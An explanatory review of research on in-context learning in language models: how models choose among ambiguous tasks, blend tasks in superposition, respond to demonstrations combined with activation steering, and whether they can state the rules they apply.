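When demonstrations are ambiguous, a model's answers show which of the candidate tasks it favours. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured these preferences in two versions of GPT-3: the base model davinci, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. In one prompt, all the reviews labelled 1 were favourable film reviews and all those labelled 0 were unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. After 16 such demonstrations, the researchers tested the model on reviews that the two rules would label differently, such as favourable restaurant reviews.

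Both models generally strongly preferred sentiment over topic, length, punctuation and the presence of particular words. On two tasks that involve comparing texts, davinci tended to prefer shallow rules, such as whether the texts share words, while text-davinci-002 preferred the rule each dataset was designed to test. Neither model had a clear preference on a dataset of toxic comments.

Si and colleagues then changed the prompts to favour one of the two rules. The first row of the table shows the average percentage of answers that followed the intended rule with the original prompts, and the other rows show the difference from that average in percentage points. The "standard" rule is the one the dataset was designed to test.

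| Change to the prompt | davinci, standard rule | text-davinci-002, standard rule | davinci, alternative rule | text-davinci-002, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Meaningful label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanation in each demonstration | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Some identifying demonstrations | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

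(The columns for the standard rule leave out sentiment, which both models already preferred.)

If labels follow a rule exactly, a single counterexample eliminates a rival rule. Yet when the prompt included demonstrations that contradicted its default rule, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative only about half the time. It kept labelling reviews by sentiment even when instructions or demonstrations indicated that the label depended on punctuation. Either its bias toward certain rules was too strong for a few counterexamples to overcome, or it used them poorly.

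Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, tested models on labelling sentences with two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location, and only one of these determines whether the label is X or Y. They compared the models with an ideal predictor, which guesses until the examples rule out one of the two tasks and is always right afterwards. With up to 20 examples, every model did considerably worse than the ideal predictor, so the models were failing to use some of the evidence.

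The best model, text-davinci-002, outperformed the human participants, who may have tired over 20 examples. People also evidently noticed some features more readily than others. When the prompt had only two examples and the instruction didn't identify the relevant feature, they scored about 50% on most tasks but 100% when the feature was negation.

Models can learn to resolve this kind of ambiguity. Tamkin and colleagues finetuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of their six tasks, and it then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two. Finetuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied gave no improvement.

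### How one ambiguous pair can mislead a model

An ambiguous demonstration can lead a model to the wrong answer even when another demonstration identifies the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name each product's maker, so the right answer is Dodge, which made the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*. But North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin, and the model answered "America".

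The researchers looked at attention heads whose outputs, when converted directly into words, describe the task, such as "cities" for capitals. Prompts with the misleading pair activated fewer "maker" heads than control prompts with pairs such as "Gmail: Google", and activated them less strongly. They activated the "country" heads more strongly.

An ideal predictor with these two candidates would have answered "Dodge", because Siri → Apple already rules out "country". The model may have responded to the kind of answer, since North Korea is a country, or it may have treated the prompt as a mixture of the two tasks. The comparison is correlational, but Yang and colleagues also showed that these heads affect the answer. When they replaced the heads' outputs in failed prompts with amplified outputs from successful ones, the model answered some of them correctly.

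A model can partly compensate for ambiguous pairs by attending more to the pairs that identify the task. Wang and colleagues studied past-tense prompts in which three of the ten pairs identified the task. They found that links between demonstrations raised the share of the function-vector heads' attention going to those three pairs from 32%, about what an equal split would give, to 61%.

### A prompt that mixes capitals and currencies

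Suppose a prompt has ten demonstrations, some pairing a country with its capital and others pairing a country with its currency, followed by "Kenya →". Both relations are equally likely before the model reads the demonstrations. As in the earlier odds calculation, under each relation the matching answer has a probability of 0.95 and the other relation's answer has a probability of 0.01.

If one relation produced the whole prompt, each capital multiplies the odds of "capital" by 95 and each currency divides them by 95. With six capitals and four currencies, the odds are 95², or about 9,000 to 1. The alternative is task superposition, in which the model performs both tasks at once and spreads its probability over their answers. In the table, the superposition columns assume that this split matches the proportion of demonstrations:

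| Capitals and currencies | Single task: Nairobi | Single task: shilling | Superposition: Nairobi | Superposition: shilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The two accounts agree when the prompt contains equal numbers of demonstrations of each task, or when all the demonstrations follow one relation. For other mixtures, the account in which the model selects a single task gives almost all the probability to one of them. The theory of Tong and colleagues is an example of this account, because it assumes one latent task per prompt.

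A Bayesian predictor could still produce a blend if its candidates included "each pair follows one of these two relations at random". Suppose this candidate treats every share of capitals as equally likely beforehand. With six capitals and four currencies, the answers are over 30,000 times more probable under this candidate than under "capital" alone, and it gives the next answer a 7/12 chance of being a capital. A proportional blend is therefore evidence against a single latent task per prompt, but not against Bayes' rule in general.

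### Task superposition in language models

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four kinds of mixture:

- adding two numbers and giving the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish
- naming a country's capital, naming its continent or writing the country in capital letters
- copying the first of two numbers, copying the second or adding them
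- giving the first or last letter of a word, in lower or upper case

Each prompt contained 20 demonstrations of each task in random order. The researchers calculated the probability of each task's complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. In all four mixtures, every model gave a non-negligible median probability to the answers of at least two tasks.

The probabilities often differed from the proportions in the prompt. In one addition prompt, Llama-3 70B gave the four right answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, instead of 0.25 each. Llama generally gave more probability to digits and Qwen to English words, while GPT-3.5 gave much more to capitals in the country mixture. In the letter mixture, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter and a lot to answers that fitted none of the tasks.

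Equal mixtures are a weak test, because a predictor that assumes a single task could also be undecided. But with 20 demonstrations of each task, small differences in the strength of the evidence would usually add up and make such a predictor favour one answer. Varying the proportions gives a clearer test. Xiong and colleagues did this with an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained from scratch. It learned eight tasks, each to copy the character at a particular position in an eight-character string. Every training prompt contained only one task.

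When a prompt mixed demonstrations of the second-character and sixth-character tasks, the trained model gave each task's answer a probability close to that task's share of the demonstrations. With an equal mixture, each answer had a probability of about one half. A model trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9 behaved similarly when the prompt mixed adding 2 with adding 6.

Training neither rewarded the model for blending tasks nor discouraged it. A mixed prompt has zero probability under every training task, so Bayes' rule with those tasks as the only candidates gives no prediction for it, and a model could respond to mixtures in many different ways and still perform perfectly in training. The blend therefore shows how the network happens to generalise.

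Larger models were better at superposition. Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six tasks that each turn one number into another, such as doubling or squaring it. They counted how many of the six right answers were among the model's six most probable outputs. The count generally rose with model size, and the larger models' probabilities were closer to each task's share of the demonstrations.

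### Blending by averaging

Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can perform several tasks in superposition. In their construction, separate heads carry out each task on every demonstration and check whether the result matches the answer shown. The model then averages these checks over the prompt and weights each task's answer to the query by its average. This blends the answers in proportion to how many demonstrations fit each task, because the construction averages the evidence, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies it. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them.

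Task vectors from Llama-3 8B suggest that pretrained models do something similar. When a prompt mixed two tasks, its task vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. When a prompt had equal numbers of demonstrations from three tasks, its vector lay near the middle of the three tasks' vectors. These positions come from a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, so the projection may hide other differences.

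To see whether a blended vector is enough to produce superposition, the researchers inserted

v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

into a prompt that contained only the query. Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for two tasks, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. When the tasks were translation into German and into Italian, the two right translations were usually the model's two most probable answers. However, the probabilities followed λ less closely than they followed the proportions in a real mixed prompt, and irrelevant answers received more probability. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending task vectors is sufficient for superposition but does not fully explain it.

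Wang and colleagues suggest that the blend might arise because capitals and currencies could both contribute to the prompt's function vector, which is close to a weighted sum of contributions from its demonstrations. The tasks could still compete in later layers.

### What happens after the first token

Superposition applies to the model's probabilities, but a user normally sees only one answer. Xiong and colleagues report that the model tends to continue with a single task after generating the first token of its answer, a behavior they call generation collapse.

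Bayes' rule would lead to the same behaviour. Suppose "Nairobi" takes two tokens, "Nai" and "robi", and the model samples "Nai". That token becomes part of the prompt, and it is far more likely under "capital" than under "currency", so the model continues with "robi". If the model always picks the most probable token, it could answer "Nairobi" every time to a prompt with slightly more capitals than currencies, even if "shilling" had a probability of 0.39. An experimenter who records only the final answer could therefore mistake superposition for the selection of a single task.

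### One word with two conflicting answers

A prompt can also give the same input two different answers. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, trained a two-layer transformer on pairs of capitals and countries, such as "Tokyo Japan". They then prompted it with one capital paired with two wrong countries, as in "Tokyo Peru, Tokyo Peru, Tokyo Kenya, Tokyo", and recorded its next prediction.

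The model usually copied whichever partner had appeared more often, and its preference switched when the two were about equally common. Sometimes it answered from its stored knowledge instead, which was more likely when the two partners were equally common or when nearly all the repetitions had the same partner.

For an idealised version of this model, Wang and Sato derive the score of each possible next word v after a repeated word q:

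score(v) ≈ log π(v | q) + τ · f(v) / F

Here π(v | q) is the probability of v after q in the training data, f(v) is how often v follows q in the prompt, F is the total number of times any word follows q there, and τ is the strength of copying. The formula explains why the model can use stored knowledge when two partners are equally common in the prompt. Suppose Japan has a stored log probability of about 0, Peru and Kenya each have a stored log probability of −6.9 (a probability of 0.001), and τ is 12. If Peru follows Tokyo six times and Kenya four times, Peru scores 7.2 − 6.9 = 0.3 and beats Japan. If each follows it five times, both score −0.9 and Japan wins. The formula does not explain why the model also used stored knowledge when one partner was much more common.

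Copying of this kind depends on each answer's share, so 60 repetitions against 40 have the same effect as six against four. For a predictor that assumes a single task, the odds depend on the difference between the counts, so 60 against 40 is much stronger evidence than six against four.

### How belief shifts as demonstrations accumulate

Demonstrations can also conflict with the model's default behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), measured how many demonstrations it takes to overcome that default. The main experiments used five personas, such as a narcissist, and asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a given statement. The prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations, all answered in character.

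The researchers combined these prompts with activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour. To find the vector, they averaged the activations for answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average for answers that do not. They then fitted this curve to the model's answers:

log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log prior odds, N is the number of demonstrations, and m is the strength of steering. γ and a scale the effects of the demonstrations and the steering. If α is zero, every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, as Bayes' rule requires for independent, equally informative demonstrations. If α is positive, later demonstrations add less.

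Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more likely than the default:

N* = [−(b + a·m) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, this takes 16 demonstrations. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number to 4. A small change in steering can therefore cause a large change in behaviour near the crossover point.

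The curve fitted Llama-3.1-8B well. On steering strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97. The fit was similar for Llama-3.1-70B, but that model adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations. The correlation was 0.96 in a test with permuted sentiment labels, which is closer to relation selection.

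Smooth S-shaped curves are fairly easy to fit with four adjustable numbers, so predicting the crossover points is a harder test. The researchers also fitted averages over many prompts, and individual prompts may behave less regularly. The curve holds only over a limited range of steering strengths, since very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50%. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

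Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior because it adds the same amount to the log odds however many demonstrations there are. However, one extra piece of evidence, such as an instruction stated once, would have the same effect. The fit supports the claim that the effects of steering and demonstrations on the log odds add, but it cannot show whether steering changes the prior or the likelihood.

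Their derivation also covers mixed prompts, although the experiments did not include any. If n₁ demonstrations follow one task and n₂ follow the other, then without steering

log odds = b + γN^(−α) · (n₁ − n₂)

When α is 0, this is the formula for a single latent task, and the probability depends on the difference between the counts. When α is 1, it depends only on the shares, as in Wang and Sato's formula for copying. With α = 1, b = 0 and γ = 2.3, the first task gets a probability of 0.61 when it has 60% of the demonstrations and 0.86 when it has 90%, so the probabilities are close to the shares. Lengthening a mixed prompt while keeping its proportions fixed would show which value of α fits better. If α is below 1, the blend should shift further towards the more common task as the prompt gets longer.

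## Whether the model can state the relation it uses

A model that answers "Ankara" after "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Australia → Canberra, Turkey →" has completed the prompt correctly. It may also have an internal variable for the relation, such as a task vector. Stating the relation is a separate ability, which the model would show by answering "each country is paired with its capital" when asked what the demonstrations have in common.

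A model can answer correctly without correctly stating the relation. Suppose the demonstrations pair countries with their capitals and the query is Kenya. A model that describes the relation as "largest city" can still answer "Nairobi", even though its description contradicts the demonstration Australia → Canberra. The two-head construction of Vasudeva and colleagues also selects the right answer without any step that produces the word "capital". A model could also describe the relation correctly and then give a wrong answer, such as "Kampala".

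### Right labels, wrong rules

*Beyond Prediction*, by Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), compares what models predict with what they can state. Each item has seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule based on at most four of them labels the item "help" or "hurt". For example, an item might be labelled "help" if its first attribute is medium or high and its fifth is low or medium. Other rules require only one of several conditions, or a minimum number of them. The researchers created 48 rules and told the models which of these three forms each rule took.

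The prompts contained 100 or 200 demonstrations. The researchers checked every rival rule of the same form and confirmed that 100 demonstrations left only one possible rule in 47 of the 48 cases, and that 200 did so in all 48. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain a failure to state the rule. For 82% of the test questions, the demonstrations determined the answer before they determined the rule, because all the remaining rules gave the same answer, just as "capital" and "largest city" both give Nairobi for Kenya.

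Four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters either labelled new items directly or stated the rule, which the researchers then applied to the same items. The ranges below cover the four models, and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50:

| Form of the rule | Accuracy of direct answers | Accuracy of the stated rule | Share of rules fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every condition must hold | 0.72–0.83 | 0.52–0.63 | 0–0.06 |
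| One condition is enough | 0.69–0.80 | 0.50–0.51 | 0 |
| A minimum number must hold | 0.67–0.73 | 0.51–0.53 | 0 |

The models' main error was to include irrelevant attributes. On average they listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes, nearly all of those available. This error alone could bring accuracy close to chance. Suppose the true rule has three conditions, each allowing two of the three values, and the stated rule adds four irrelevant conditions of the same kind. If every condition must hold, the stated rule accepts only (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, of the items that help, and its accuracy on a balanced test is 60%. If one condition is enough, the stated rule rejects only (1/3)⁴, or about 1%, of the items that hurt, and its accuracy is 51%.

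The stated rules gave the wrong label to 32–39% of the items that the same model had labelled correctly. The models scored 76–100% when given the true rule in plain English, so difficulty in applying rules is not the main reason for the gap. But the direct answers were far from perfect, and a model could have produced many of them by comparing each item with similar demonstrations. The results therefore do not show that the models had the right rule internally but could not express it.

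### Hints and training

Liu and colleagues also gave the models parts of the rule as hints. Naming the relevant attributes raised recovery to 19–84% when every condition had to hold, but left it at zero for the other two forms. Adding the allowed values raised it to 81–100% for the first two forms, but the hint then contained the entire rule, so the models only had to repeat it.

A misleading hint is a better test because the model has to correct it from the demonstrations. When the hint included one unnecessary value for each relevant attribute, recovery fell to 31–97% for rules in which every condition must hold and to 0–38% for rules in which one is enough. But the prompt presented the hint as fact, so some models may have trusted it without checking. In the tests without this misleading hint, asking the models to reason step by step or revise their rules did not reliably help.

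Training did help. The researchers finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 rules of the "minimum number" type and tested it on new ones:

| Training | Accuracy of direct answers | Share of rules fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Stating rules only | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Stating rules and predicting labels | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The jointly trained model did about as well on the two forms of rule it had not seen in training. Training on rules alone reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance, so learning to state a rule does not automatically improve prediction. Joint training improved both, but the experiment cannot show whether learning to state rules contributed to the better predictions, because it had no model trained only to predict labels.

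### Newer models and other kinds of rule

Three of the four models in the main comparison date from 2024, and the fourth from January 2025. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash, in a text adventure. The player must work out from earlier episodes how a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. These demonstrations are again enough to identify the rule.

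The game score is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency score. If there are n possible weapons and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is (n/t − 1)/(n − 1), which is 1 on the first attempt and 0 on the last. A separate score from 0 to 1 measures how well the player states the rule. The table lists the game score first and the rule score second. Its "random order" column gives the average game score, calculated from the formula, of a player who tries every weapon once in random order.

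| Rule for the weapon | Random order | Gemini-3.1-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets size, role sets colour | 0.23 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.93, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.79 |
| Class sets size, with one exception | 0.36 | 0.60, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.42 | 0.78, 1.00 |
| Class decides what role controls | 0.29 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.35, 0.00 | 0.57, 0.64 |

Gemini's result on the rule with an exception is the clearest case of a model succeeding without stating the rule correctly. On the last rule, both models did little better than random order, so their low scores for stating it do not show a gap between using a rule and stating it. Zheng and colleagues also point out that a model can sometimes succeed by copying a weapon from the demonstrations. Across all models and tasks, the scores for using a rule and for stating it had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the seven human players.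 The newer models therefore still show a gap, though it is smaller on some rules. Each reply was limited to 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

When models reason at length, the rules they state match their answers more often. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three reasoning models to solve grid puzzles and state the rule in the same reply. The answer followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. But on puzzles in text form, about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in an unintended way. For people, the figure was about 7%, although about 19% of their rules could not be classified. A rule that fits the examples in an unintended way is like "largest city" in a prompt whose examples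 do not rule it out.

The gap reversed when the puzzles were presented as images, with o3 stating the intended rule for 40.0% of them but solving only 29.2%.

Some relations are also easier to put into words than others. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a prompt. A second model tried to reconstruct the prompt from the labelled texts alone, and the researchers compared the labels that the two prompts produced. Across about 1,200 concepts, models could convey local patterns, such as a joke that ends with a surprise, but struggled with concepts tied to identity, such as "comic voice". "Capital" is a single familiar word, so models can probably state it much more easily than an arbitrary combination of attributes. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) points out that people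 can learn rules they cannot articulate. A model's failure to state a rule therefore does not prove that it lacks the rule.

### Passing through a country that the prompt never names

Researchers have to look inside the model to find an unstated variable. Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-27B prompts such as "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai,". The answer is Beijing, which the model could reach directly from Shanghai or by first inferring that Shanghai is in China.

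To test whether two attention heads carry the finished answer or the country, the researchers used activation patching with a second prompt that paired universities with telephone codes. They copied the heads' output at the last token from the university prompt into the city prompt. For example, the university prompt might end with a Canadian university and the city prompt with Florence. If the heads carry the finished answer, the patch should make Canada's telephone code more likely. If they carry the country, it should make Ottawa more likely, because the rest of the model is still computing a capital.

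Before the patch, the other country's capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands when the model's possible answers were ordered by probability. Afterwards it was in the top ten at least 73% of the time, and it came first more than 40% of the time. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the country as an intermediate step, though it may also use other routes, since the patch often failed to put the new capital first.

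Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, distinguish capitals from telephone codes. Their outputs stayed similar when the researchers shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so these heads seem to respond to the kind of answer shown. The model appears to combine a country from the earlier heads with an answer type from the later ones.

The patch had much less effect with two demonstrations than with 20, even though the heads already distinguished countries to some extent with two. More demonstrations therefore seem to help the model both represent the country and use it. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 had a weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism.

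Hong and colleagues did not ask Gemma to describe the relation, but another of their experiments shows that a model can use an internal variable for a relation it cannot state in words. They trained a two-layer transformer, whose only tokens were numbers, on pairs such as "5, 9" and "3, 7", in which the second number is the first plus a hidden constant. The task vectors for different constants lay almost exactly on a line, ordered by the size of the constant. Inserting a vector from between two of them made the model add an intermediate constant.

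Converting a task vector into words may not reveal the relation's name. For example, the function vector that Todd and colleagues built for capitalising words gives "Vanilla", "Copy" and "Adapter", which resemble answers to the task but do not name it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested vectors for 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some vectors that gave over 90% accuracy still translated into incoherent lists of words. One of Hendel and colleagues' vectors did give the word "capital", so how readable a vector is varies with the model and the method.

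### Does inferring the task improve generalisation?

One might expect a model that works out the task explicitly to generalise better than one that compares the query with the demonstrations. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested this by building the separation into the network:

standard model: p(y | x, D)

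explicit model: p(y | x, z(D))

In the explicit model, one network compresses the demonstrations D into a short vector z. A second network receives only z and the query x, so it cannot compare the query with individual demonstrations. The researchers trained both kinds of model, with the same number of parameters, from scratch on regression, classification and reasoning tasks. They then tested the models on numerical inputs spread three times as widely as in training, or on new combinations of familiar task components.

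The explicit models did no better than the standard ones. Both kinds became much less accurate on the wider regression inputs, though the standard model's accuracy fell slightly less. Yet in most tasks a simple linear readout could recover the true task variable from z, so the explicit models had usually inferred the task. Training them directly to predict the true variable barely improved their performance.

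The researchers found the weakness in the second network. In linear regression, for example, a model might correctly infer a slope of 2 but multiply by it accurately only for inputs like those in training. When the researchers replaced the second network with the true formula, performance on unfamiliar inputs improved greatly in most tasks. The exception was nonlinear regression, where the task variable was another network's full set of weights and was probably too hard to infer.

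This result suggests that explicit task inference is not enough for good in-context learning. It also shows that a standard transformer can match one built to infer the task explicitly, though it may still infer the task in a less visible form. The comparison used small models trained on artificial or specialised data, so it does not settle how much explicit inference would help a language model. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found a related weakness in pretrained models. Even advanced reasoning models did not fully solve its test, which required them to use a structure learned from the prompt in a new task.

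The explicit design made the models easier to interpret. When Mittal and colleagues changed the task information in z, the predictions changed to fit the new task. They ran the same search on the standard transformers and found no comparable place to intervene.
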